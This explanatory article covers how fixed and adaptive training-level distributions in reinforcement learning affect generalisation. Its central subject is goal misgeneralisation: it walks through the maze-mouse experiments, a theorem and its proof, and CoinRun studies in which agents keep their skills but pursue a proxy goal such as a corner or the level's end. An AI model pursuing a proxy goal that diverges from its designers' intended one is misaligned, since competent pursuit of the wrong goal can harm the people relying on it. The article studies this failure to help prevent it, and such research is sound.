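# Fixed and adaptive level distributions in reinforcement learning and their effect on generalisation

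## Levels, training distributions and two kinds of generalisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of an environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward, which the designer has set up to be high when things go well. Researchers who want an agent to cope with new situations train it on many versions of the environment, called levels, such as mazes with different walls or game stages with different obstacles. Somebody has to decide which levels the agent trains on and how often.

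Researchers usually fix the mix of training levels before training starts. Newer methods change the mix during training, based on how the agent is doing. The mix affects how skilled an agent becomes. It can also affect what the agent learns to pursue, which is much harder to see from a training score.

### Policies, returns and policy updates

An agent could be a mouse in a maze that contains a piece of cheese. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each possible action. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

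To compare policies one needs a single score for each. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for a little less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The expected return is the average of this sum over any randomness in the environment and the policy's choices. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained such a mouse with γ = 0.999. A mouse that reaches the cheese in ten steps collects about 0.99, one that takes a hundred steps collects about 0.91, and one that never arrives collects 0. Shorter routes earn a slightly higher return, but reaching the cheese at all makes a much larger difference.

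The usual way to raise the expected return is a policy-gradient method. The agent plays for a while, the algorithm estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and an update makes the better actions more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), reuses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how much they can change the policy. With a typical setting of this limit, called clipping, once an action that worked well is 20% more probable than when the agent collected the data, making it more probable still doesn't improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the version with clipping averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit averaged −0.39, which was negative because of a very low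 score on one task.

PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). The mouse is trained with PPO, which learns only from episodes the agent has just played, so a mistake that would only show up in some other maze does not affect the update.

### Levels and level distributions

A level is one configuration of an environment. In the mouse environment, a level consists of a layout of walls, the mouse's starting square and the cheese's square.

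Many standard benchmarks in reinforcement learning have, in effect, a single level. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that work on Atari games and on the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics engine tests a policy in exactly the environment it trained on. This gives little idea of how the policy would do anywhere else. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents which have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail badly on the eleventh. They built CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices in the layout. With about four billion seeds available, they could test agents on levels not used in training, and they found that agents overfit to surprisingly large training sets.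 The standard protocol for Procgen, a later suite of games built on the same principle, is to train on 200 levels and test on all the levels the generator can produce.

The level distribution is the set of probabilities with which levels come up, in training or in deployment. Nobody writes these out maze by maze. They follow from the recipe in the generator, and the main recipe that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used is short:

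1. Put the cheese in the top-left corner of a 13 × 13 grid.
2. Turn each of the other squares into a wall with probability 25%, independently of the rest.
3. Drop the mouse on one of the squares still free.

The recipe does not even guarantee a path from mouse to cheese, so a few of its mazes have no solution.

Write θ for a level, Λ for a level distribution, and V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ. The usual objective is the average

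$$V(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

which one could estimate by drawing a level, letting the agent play, noting the return, and repeating until the mean settles. Standard training tries to make this number as large as possible. Each level counts in proportion to how often it turns up, and a level that never turns up does not count at all.

An agent with a high average score on its training distribution may generalise in a weaker sense, to new levels from the same distribution, or in a stronger sense, to levels from a different one. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between tests of the two. They also doubt that anyone can improve generalisation in general, because without some assumption about how levels vary, a change that helps in one setting could do harm in another. It is therefore useful to know what a given training distribution varies and what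 it keeps fixed.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training on levels sampled from a fixed, usually broad, distribution. The name comes from robotics. A robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware can damage itself or injure someone, and it may need millions of samples, which take thousands of hours to collect. Simulators are fast and safe, but they get many small details wrong, such as the play in gears, the bending and wear of parts, and the noise in camera images. Engineers call this difference the reality gap. They traditionally try to close it by tuning the simulator until it matches the robot, which is slow and error-prone.

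Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, varied the simulator so much that the real world might look to the network like one more variation. Each training image had its own camera position and lighting, up to ten irrelevant objects on the table, and unrealistic textures (flat colours, gradients, checkerboards). A network trained only on these images located real objects in 480 webcam pictures with an average error of about 1.5 cm. Its error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the gap between simulation and reality had narrowed a lot but not closed.

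This was an object detector trained on labelled pictures, not a reinforcement learning agent, although people now cite the work as the origin of a method for training policies. The idea already existed for control. Tobin and colleagues credit Sadeghi and Levine, who had flown a real quadrotor with a policy trained in varied simulated scenes, and Mordatch and collaborators, who had trained a controller on a collection of slightly different physics models.

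For policies, the method means maximising average return over many simulators. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) says it is appealing because it works when the target environment is unknown or hard to train in, and because in several robotics projects the resulting policy ran on the physical machine with no further training. It is also very simple to run. In each round of PPO in the mouse experiments, the generator produces a fresh batch of mazes, the agent plays 256 of them in parallel for 128 steps each, and the algorithm updates the policy on that experience. The mouse's performance does not affect which mazes the generator produces. The method's simplicity has probably contributed as much to its popularity as the robotics results have, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the method the standard technique for complex environments.

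Engineers usually start by calibrating the simulator to the real system, so that the random variation around it covers what the robot will meet. How broad the training distribution is also depends on which properties they choose to vary, because anything they leave out stays the same in every level, whether or not they meant it to. Tobin and colleagues varied lights, textures and camera angles, but deliberately kept the table's height fixed because a single uncalibrated camera could not have recovered it.

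### Two ways to fail in a new level

The mouse's generator has a gap of this sort, because it always puts the cheese in the top-left corner. The distribution is otherwise broad by most standards. The walls can be arranged in more than 10^50 ways, and over a full training run of 200 million steps the mouse sees about 1.5 million mazes, almost never the same one twice.

Suppose the trained mouse now enters a maze with the cheese somewhere else. It might bump into walls and get nowhere. Or it might navigate efficiently to the top-left corner, passing the cheese if necessary, and stay there until the episode ends after 128 steps. Its return is 0 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by return alone.

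In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call the blundering a capability generalisation failure and the trip to the corner goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, whether or not its network represents the corner as a target.

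They argue that the second failure may be more dangerous. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use everything it has learned to bring about arbitrarily bad states. This is an argument about more powerful systems, not a measurement, and a mouse sitting in a corner is harmless. Still, it explains why the distinction has drawn so much attention from people who work on AI safety. Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction in 2018, between benign and malign failures to generalise.

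Goal misgeneralisation is also a separate problem from a badly written reward. When a designer rewards the wrong thing, the unwanted behaviour scores well on the reward as written. In the maze example, the reward is correct because the mouse receives it only for getting the cheese, and the corner-seeking mouse scores badly in the new maze.

To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how likely it is that an agent's path came from something pursuing one of a range of possible rewards with how likely it is that the path came from an arbitrary, unoptimised policy. In a small grid world they could calculate both. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when the starting square changed. The calculation quickly becomes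 impossible in larger environments, as they concede, and it needs a prior over goals that is hard to justify. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a cruder check that scales better. They score the trained policy a second time, using a reward for reaching the corner that played no part in training. If the mouse scores badly on reaching the cheese but well on reaching the corner, it is still competent.

### The mouse, the corner and the choice of levels

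In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed using a navigation task to test for misplaced goals. Langosco and colleagues turned this proposal into an experiment by modifying Procgen's maze game, with the cheese in the top-right corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simpler version and moved the cheese to the top-left corner. The rest of this account uses the top-left position.

When the cheese is in the corner of a maze, a shortest path to the cheese is also a shortest path to the corner, so a mouse that perfectly follows the instruction "go to the cheese" gets the same return as one that perfectly follows "go to the corner". The two instructions lead to different behaviour only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A training distribution may contain none of these mazes, or a few, so that the cheese is usually but not always in the corner. If the distribution is fixed,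 the share of these mazes stays the same throughout training, however the mouse behaves in them.

An adaptive curriculum changes the level distribution during training according to how the agent performs. Automatic Domain Randomization was a step in this direction in robotics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes it as training on simulated environments of increasing difficulty. Unsupervised environment design (UED) goes further by having an algorithm choose or construct the levels. In the best-known version, the algorithm looks for levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. This is meant to speed up learning and make the agent's skills more robust.

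The same search might also help the agent learn the intended goal. A mouse that always heads for the corner succeeds in most of its mazes and fails in the few where the cheese is elsewhere. A search for high regret should find those few. If the algorithm then trains the mouse on more of them, going to the corner is no longer a good strategy. The question is whether choosing levels in response to the agent changes which goal it learns, and under what conditions.

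## Why the wrong goal can score almost perfectly in training

If the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner gets almost as high an average return as one that always runs to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalised this observation into a theorem about training on a fixed level distribution. The algebra is easy, but the definitions need more care because they determine when a level gives an agent any reason to prefer the intended goal.

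### Levels that separate the two goals

The definitions compare two reward functions in the same environment. The true goal, written R, is the reward the designer intends and uses in training. The proxy goal, written R̃, is a different reward that plays no part in training. For the mouse, R pays 1 for collecting the cheese, and R̃ pays 1 the first time the mouse steps into the corner. Write V^R(π; θ) for the expected return when R supplies the rewards, and V^R̃(π; θ) when R̃ does. A level is non-distinguishing if

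$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In such a level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there does not penalise an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly.

A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal misses the best true return by more than C:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)$$

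The constant C ≥ 0 sets how large the loss has to be. When C = 0, every level falls into one of the two classes, but with a larger C some levels fall into neither, because pursuing the proxy there causes some loss, though never more than C.

In the mouse's mazes, the class depends on where the cheese is and what the mouse can reach.

| Maze | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, with a route to it | Non-distinguishing | A shortest path to the corner is a shortest path to the cheese |
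| Cheese in the corner, no route | Non-distinguishing | Every policy gets 0 for both goals |
| Cheese elsewhere, routes to both cheese and corner | Distinguishing | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese elsewhere, with a route, but no route to the corner | Distinguishing | Every policy is optimal for the corner goal, including one that avoids the cheese |
| Cheese elsewhere, no route to it | Non-distinguishing | No policy can get the cheese, so running to the corner loses nothing |

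The definitions do not treat the two goals equally. In a maze where walls surround the cheese but the corner is open, a mouse that wanders aimlessly is optimal for the cheese goal, since no mouse could do better, but does poorly on the corner goal. The maze still counts as non-distinguishing, because a mouse that runs to the corner gives up no cheese and so training does not correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether training discourages pursuing the proxy goal at the expense of the true goal, so they ignore cases where only the proxy goal suffers.

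Their full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", where "possibly" means that only some proxy-optimal policy has to do badly. In a maze with routes to both places, a mouse could visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese. This is as good for the corner goal as staying in the corner, because that goal ignores everything after the first visit. With the discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 30 steps lowers the true return by only about 0.03, so training in that maze would hardly penalise this mouse, though it would penalise one that stays in the corner.

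The losses in these mazes are large when they occur. Every shortest route on the grid fits within the 128-step limit, so a mouse that takes the shortest route to the cheese earns at least 0.88, while one that stays in the corner earns 0. Every maze with reachable cheese outside the corner is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 0.88.

A level's class also depends on the proxy goal. If the cheese were always yellow, and nothing else in the maze were, "go to the yellow object" would also be a proxy goal. A training distribution that moved the cheese around the maze could then contain many levels that distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner, but none that distinguish it from going to the yellow object.

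### Training and deployment distributions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as an increase in the probability of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. The remaining probability is on non-distinguishing levels. The shift is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely sees in training the kind of level it will mostly face in deployment.

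The experiments mix the corner generator with a second one that puts the cheese on any free square. The nominal α is the share of mazes from the second generator, and the deployment test uses only that generator. The true shares are slightly lower than nominal, because walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the second generator's mazes and the cheese occasionally lands in the corner by chance. A nominal α of 1% is really about 0.92%.

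The definition fixes only the share of levels in each class. The levels within a class may also change between training and deployment, for instance to mazes with denser walls.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Training never finds the exact best policy, because it runs for a limited time on a limited sample of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming only that training produces a policy whose average return on the training distribution is within a threshold ε of the best possible. They scale rewards so that returns lie between 0 and 1.

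Theorem 1 then has a single condition, α ≤ ε. If it holds, there is a policy with all of these properties:

- its average true return in training is within ε of the best possible;
- in deployment it is optimal for the proxy goal;
- in deployment its average true return falls short of the best possible by more than βC.

The proof builds this policy, π, level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, π follows a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal but has a true return more than C below the best possible. Such a policy exists by the definition of a C-distinguishing level. In every other level, π follows any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal. The agent can see the whole maze, so a single policy can act differently in each level. The combined policy π is therefore optimal for the proxy goal in every level.

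To find its training score, compare it with a policy π\* that is optimal for the true goal in every level. Split the training distribution Λ into its distinguishing part D and its non-distinguishing part N. On N the two policies earn the same, by the definition of a non-distinguishing level. On D the policy π earns at least 0, since no return is negative. So

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \alpha\cdot 0 + (1-\alpha)\,V^R(\pi^*;N) = V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda) - \alpha\,V^R(\pi^*;D) \ge V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda) - \alpha$$

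No return exceeds 1, so even if π gets zero return in the distinguishing levels, it loses at most α on average. Since α is no larger than ε, π counts as a successful result of training.

In deployment, a level is distinguishing with probability β, and on such levels π's return falls short of the best possible by more than C. On non-distinguishing levels, π achieves the best return. Its average loss is therefore more than βC, which completes the proof.

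The size of the loss in a distinguishing level hardly matters in training, because it is multiplied by the small share α. In deployment, the same loss is multiplied by β, which may be close to 1.

### What this looks like in numbers

Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every level, and the corner policy gets 1 in non-distinguishing levels and 0.1 in distinguishing ones. It falls 0.9 short of the best return in each distinguishing level, so C can be anything just below 0.9. If distinguishing levels make up a fraction α = 0.01 of training levels and β = 1 of deployment levels, the corner policy averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991 in training and 0.1 in deployment.

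The 0.009 difference in average return between the corner policy and the best policy would be hard to notice on a training curve. In the real mouse mazes, about 18% of the levels with the cheese in the corner have no route to the cheese, so individual returns are a mixture of zeros and values near 1. The average over a batch of 256 such levels therefore varies by roughly 0.02 from one batch to the next, more than twice the difference between the two policies.

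Averages also don't show how rarely the agent meets a distinguishing level. With α = 0.001, a batch of 256 mazes contains 0.26 distinguishing levels on average, and the probability that it contains none is about 77% (0.999^256). The table gives the same figures for the range of positive α below 1 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, based on the nominal α and a full run of about 1.56 million mazes.

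| α | Corner policy's training score | Distinguishing levels per batch | Batches with none | Distinguishing levels in a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 25.6 | 0% | 156,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 2.6 | 8% | 15,600 |
| 0.001 | 0.9991 | 0.26 | 77% | 1,560 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99991 | 0.026 | 97% | 156 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999991 | 0.0026 | 99.7% | 16 |

A batch with no distinguishing level contains no evidence that the goal is the cheese rather than the corner. The update can make the mouse better at getting round walls, which helps with both goals, but it can't correct the mouse's goal. When a batch includes a distinguishing level, that level supplies 128 of the batch's 32,768 steps.

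Even those steps may teach the mouse little. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies each adjustment by the reward that followed the action, so an episode that ends without cheese adds nothing to the update. PPO compares the return with a prediction, so an unexpected return of 0 makes the actions that led to it less likely. But the mouse still has to reach the cheese, perhaps by accident, before the algorithm has a better action to reinforce. A mouse that is already good at going straight to the corner will seldom reach cheese elsewhere by accident.

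### Approximate optimisation and longer training

When α is above 0, the failure depends on training being approximate. An exactly optimal policy has to be optimal in every level with a nonzero probability of appearing, so Theorem 1 would not apply if training found one. The corner policy would lose 0.009 in the example, and perfect optimisation would remove that loss.

If α is exactly 0, the condition α ≤ ε holds even for ε = 0, so the corner policy is one of the exact optima of the training objective. Neither better optimisation nor further training on the same distribution can rule it out.

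Because no level can contribute a negative loss, the agent's average loss over all training levels is at least α times its average loss over the distinguishing ones. So if α is positive and the overall loss is at most ε, the average loss on distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.1. With α = 0.001, the same guarantee requires ε = 0.0001. The bound also holds in deployment as long as the distinguishing levels there come from the same generator as in training, which they do in the mouse experiments.

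Longer training should therefore help in principle. More updates on more levels bring the policy closer to the best average return, which makes ε smaller, until ε/α is small enough to exclude the corner policy. In practice, as α falls, the required precision grows in proportion to 1/α and the data that could provide it become rarer. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for longer, the failure became slightly less common, with diminishing returns at the lowest values of α.

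Engineers can't set ε directly, and in most environments they can't measure it either, because the best possible average return is unknown. They usually stop training when the training curve has been flat for a while. A flat curve may mean that the policy is nearly optimal, or that the remaining improvement lies in levels the agent rarely sees.

### Which near-optimal policy does training find?

Theorem 1 proves that the failure is possible but does not give the probability that training will end in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they do not model which policies training is more likely to produce. When α = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, both the corner policy and the policy that goes to the cheese in every maze are good enough to count as results of training.

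Many stranger policies also lose at most 0.01. For example, a mouse could solve every maze with the cheese in the corner and stand still in all the others, or it could act perfectly in all but an arbitrary 1% of mazes. The proof holds for any behaviour in a sufficiently rare set of levels, so it doesn't explain why an agent would pursue a proxy by running to the corner instead of simply stopping. That depends on how learning extends the behaviour that works in common levels to the rare ones. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some policies over others that fit the training experience equally well.

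Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation that they regard as necessary but not sufficient. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. A proxy must also correlate with the true goal in training and diverge from it later. They think both conditions are easily met, because most realistic tasks need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. In their view, whether the failure happens depends mostly on inductive bias.

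Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn. A proxy may depend on simpler features. An agent can learn to go to the corner, for example, without using any information about where the cheese is. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. If an agent needs keys to open chests but is rewarded only for opening the chests, it will succeed at picking up keys earlier and more often than at opening chests. They also cite work by Singh and co-authors in which agents with limited experience or computation often collected more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy. A preference for proxies can therefore help a learner as long as pursuing the proxy still leads to the true reward.

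One experiment shows how much inductive bias can matter on its own. In a variant of the mouse environment, most training mazes have the cheese lying on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish one grid, as the cheese has, agents trained on a fixed distribution were fairly robust even at small α. When they added identical copies of the dish's grid, the same training method became much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish. The copies add no information and change neither α nor the return of any policy, so Theorem 1 applies identically to both cases.

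The preference for simple policies may also be connected to the amount of training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyse an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible policies and updates it as episodes come in. A group of similar policies gains or loses weight according to a score, lower being better, which after n episodes is approximately

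$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

Here G is the policy's average regret. The number λ measures the complexity of the policy: it is low when many nearby settings of the network's parameters do almost equally well. For small n a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. As n grows, the regret term grows faster than the complexity term and the better policy takes over. If the better policy has complexity higher by δλ and regret lower by δG, the change happens at the n\* that solves

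$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

For the corner and the cheese in the earlier example, δG is 0.9α, so the learner switches from the corner to the cheese later when distinguishing levels are rarer. If δλ were 10, a value chosen only for illustration, the idealised learner would switch after about 10,000 episodes with α = 0.01 and after about 131,000 with α = 0.001.

Elliott and colleagues tested the general pattern on an open grid with no inner walls, small enough that they could calculate regret exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the corner for a third of the episodes and could be anywhere on the grid for the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then moved towards the top-left region in a fixed way, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight for the cheese. At each change,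 regret dropped quickly and the estimated complexity rose. This fits the idea that agents learn a simple corner-seeking policy first, even when the cheese is elsewhere in most episodes. The formula is a less reliable guide to real training times, because nobody has yet established how the idealised learner relates to ordinary gradient-based training.

Simplicity is also hard to judge in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random mazes. If no other object appears in training, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" are both perfect proxies, with α = 0. They offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object predicted the more popular one in about 90%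 of pairs left out of the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In a similar maze test, Langosco and colleagues had found an agent that preferred colour to shape, so the bias between these two features seems to depend on details of the set-up.

Earlier training also affected what the agents pursued. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one object and then on another, it often kept some preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new object's other feature less. So an agent may be slow to learn the feature the designer cares about if it already relies on another that still works. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one random seed per agent. A version of their predictive model that ignored training order predicted almost as well as the full model, which suggests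 that order explains only a small part of the differences in what these agents pursued.

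## What agents trained on fixed sets of levels have learned

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers measured how many training levels an agent needs to become competent in new ones, and what competent agents then head for. Whether an agent goes for the coin or the far wall matters only once it can cross the level. The studies mostly used small networks and simple games, so they show that certain failures can happen, but not how often today's systems fail.

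### How many levels competence takes

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on eight sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000, to see how test success depends on the number of training levels. A ninth agent got a new level in every episode and saw about two million in total. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played 10,000 episodes on new levels from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. The table gives average success rates for the better of their two main networks.

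| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels had the highest training score in the table but failed a third of the new levels. The choice of network also mattered, as a smaller one reached only 90.0% on new levels even with unlimited training levels.

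The number of training levels needed to generalise depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of squares around it, 1,000 training mazes gave 68.1% success on new ones and 16,000 gave 87.5%. The gap between training and test closed only at about 128,000 mazes, with 99.1% success on both.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on the 16 games of the Procgen suite, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, beyond a certain training set size, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. They attributed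 the higher training scores to an implicit curriculum, in which levels differ in difficulty and skills learned in some carry over to others.

They also tried the opposite extreme, a fixed sequence of levels like that of an Atari game. Every episode began at level one, the agent moved on when it succeeded, and the first failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the same agents played levels in random order, their results showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

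### A finite training set leaves the environment uncertain

These results look like ordinary overfitting, which one would treat with more data or the usual methods from supervised learning. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning has an additional problem. The policy that is optimal on the training levels can be a poor choice for new levels, even if both come from the same distribution.

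Their example is a robot that feeds otters and has to find the otter enclosure in each zoo it visits. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. In every training zoo the map is better, because the robot can learn to read all of those maps perfectly. Standard training looks for the best policy in the training zoos, so it teaches the robot to read maps rather than peek. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to peek.

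The map contains all the information the robot needs, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. The robot is uncertain because it has seen too few maps to know how to read them all. Ghosh and colleagues model this by treating the environment itself as unknown. An environment M here means the complete rules, including what happens and what pays in levels the agent has never seen. Many environments agree on the training levels and differ elsewhere. Given the training experience D and some prior belief, Bayes' rule assigns each candidate a probability P(M | D). At the start of each test episode, one can imagine drawing an environment from these probabilities and not telling the agent which one it is in. The expected test return of a policy π is then

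$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where J_M(π) is the expected return of π in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues call this imagined problem the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that determines the outcome, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge. The equation is exact if the true environment really is a draw from the prior. Nobody can write down such a prior for a video game, so in practice the account mainly explains what kind of behaviour generalises.

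An agent should therefore try something else when its first attempt fails. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item, lost one point for each wrong answer, and kept guessing at the same picture until it was right. A standard agent learned to give one answer per picture, so on a new picture it was either right at once or repeated the same wrong answer for the rest of the episode. Two variants performed equally well in training but better than the standard agent on new pictures. After a first mistake, one guessed at random and the other tried the remaining labels in order of confidence.

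To see how large the difference can be, suppose the evidence gives "shirt" an 80% chance and "coat" a 20% chance, and the agent has 20 guesses.

- An agent that always answers "shirt" makes 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong guesses on average.
- An agent that switches to "coat" after one failure makes 0.2.
- An agent with no memory can't switch, but it can answer at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right. Here this means "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, which gives about 0.8 wrong guesses.

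So some randomness helps an agent that can't remember its failures. This may explain why, when Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels, making the agents' actions more random during training raised test success more than any of several standard methods against overfitting. Those methods, which included penalties on large weights and random coloured patches over the image, also helped. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that such all-purpose randomness can fail arbitrarily badly, because the right amount depends on what the agent is unsure of. An agent that should act decisively in a familiar kind of maze may do better to explore in an unfamiliar one.

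Ghosh and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels, and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, the method beat PPO on new levels in three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in a fourth, BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, while the new method avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent all the environments that fit the agent's experience.

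The training levels can also leave unclear what the reward depends on. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, the agent's experience is equally consistent with a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end.

### CoinRun with the coin always at the end

In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right in both training and test levels. The 98.3% in the table therefore measures how well agents cross new levels. An agent that just runs to the right would score the same as one that has learned to go to the coin.

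Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents trained in CoinRun had learned to reach the coin or to run to the end of the level. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, far more than competence in CoinRun requires, with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

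Next they trained a series of agents with different shares of randomly placed coins and counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had failed in capability, which they measured in levels of the same kind as the training levels. An agent that missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end had pursued the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced the second kind of failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The other 98,000 levels already varied in layout and enemies, but that variation had not helped agents learn the right goal.

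Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs. They too found that agents trained with the coin at the end usually ran past a coin in the middle. They then widened the stretch in which every training coin could appear, rather than scattering a few coins over the whole level. Spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

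Both remedies were enough in CoinRun, but they gave the agent different exceptions to "run to the end". Shah and colleagues placed coins in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so the last 20% has three possible positions and about two thirds of the training coins lay slightly short of the end. Langosco and colleagues displaced few coins, but those could be anywhere in the level, so their agent met rarer but larger exceptions.

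### Coins collected in passing

An agent trained with the coin in a fixed place still gets it surprisingly often when it is placed randomly. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent this way on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a comparison, this rate is not enough to tell how often the agent was seeking the coin.

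An agent that had learned nothing served as a comparison. It switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, and it collected the coin in 55.50% of the levels. The agent crosses a CoinRun level from left to right, so anything that keeps moving right will often touch the coin.

The remaining difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance with 50,000 levels, but it need not mean that the agent learned to seek coins. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the trained agent avoids monsters and pits and gets stuck less often, so it travels further and passes more coins. This fits their observations of the agent's play. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. They made the comparison while presenting their own remedy. Their scoring also differs from that of Langosco and colleagues,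 so the two groups' percentages are not directly comparable.

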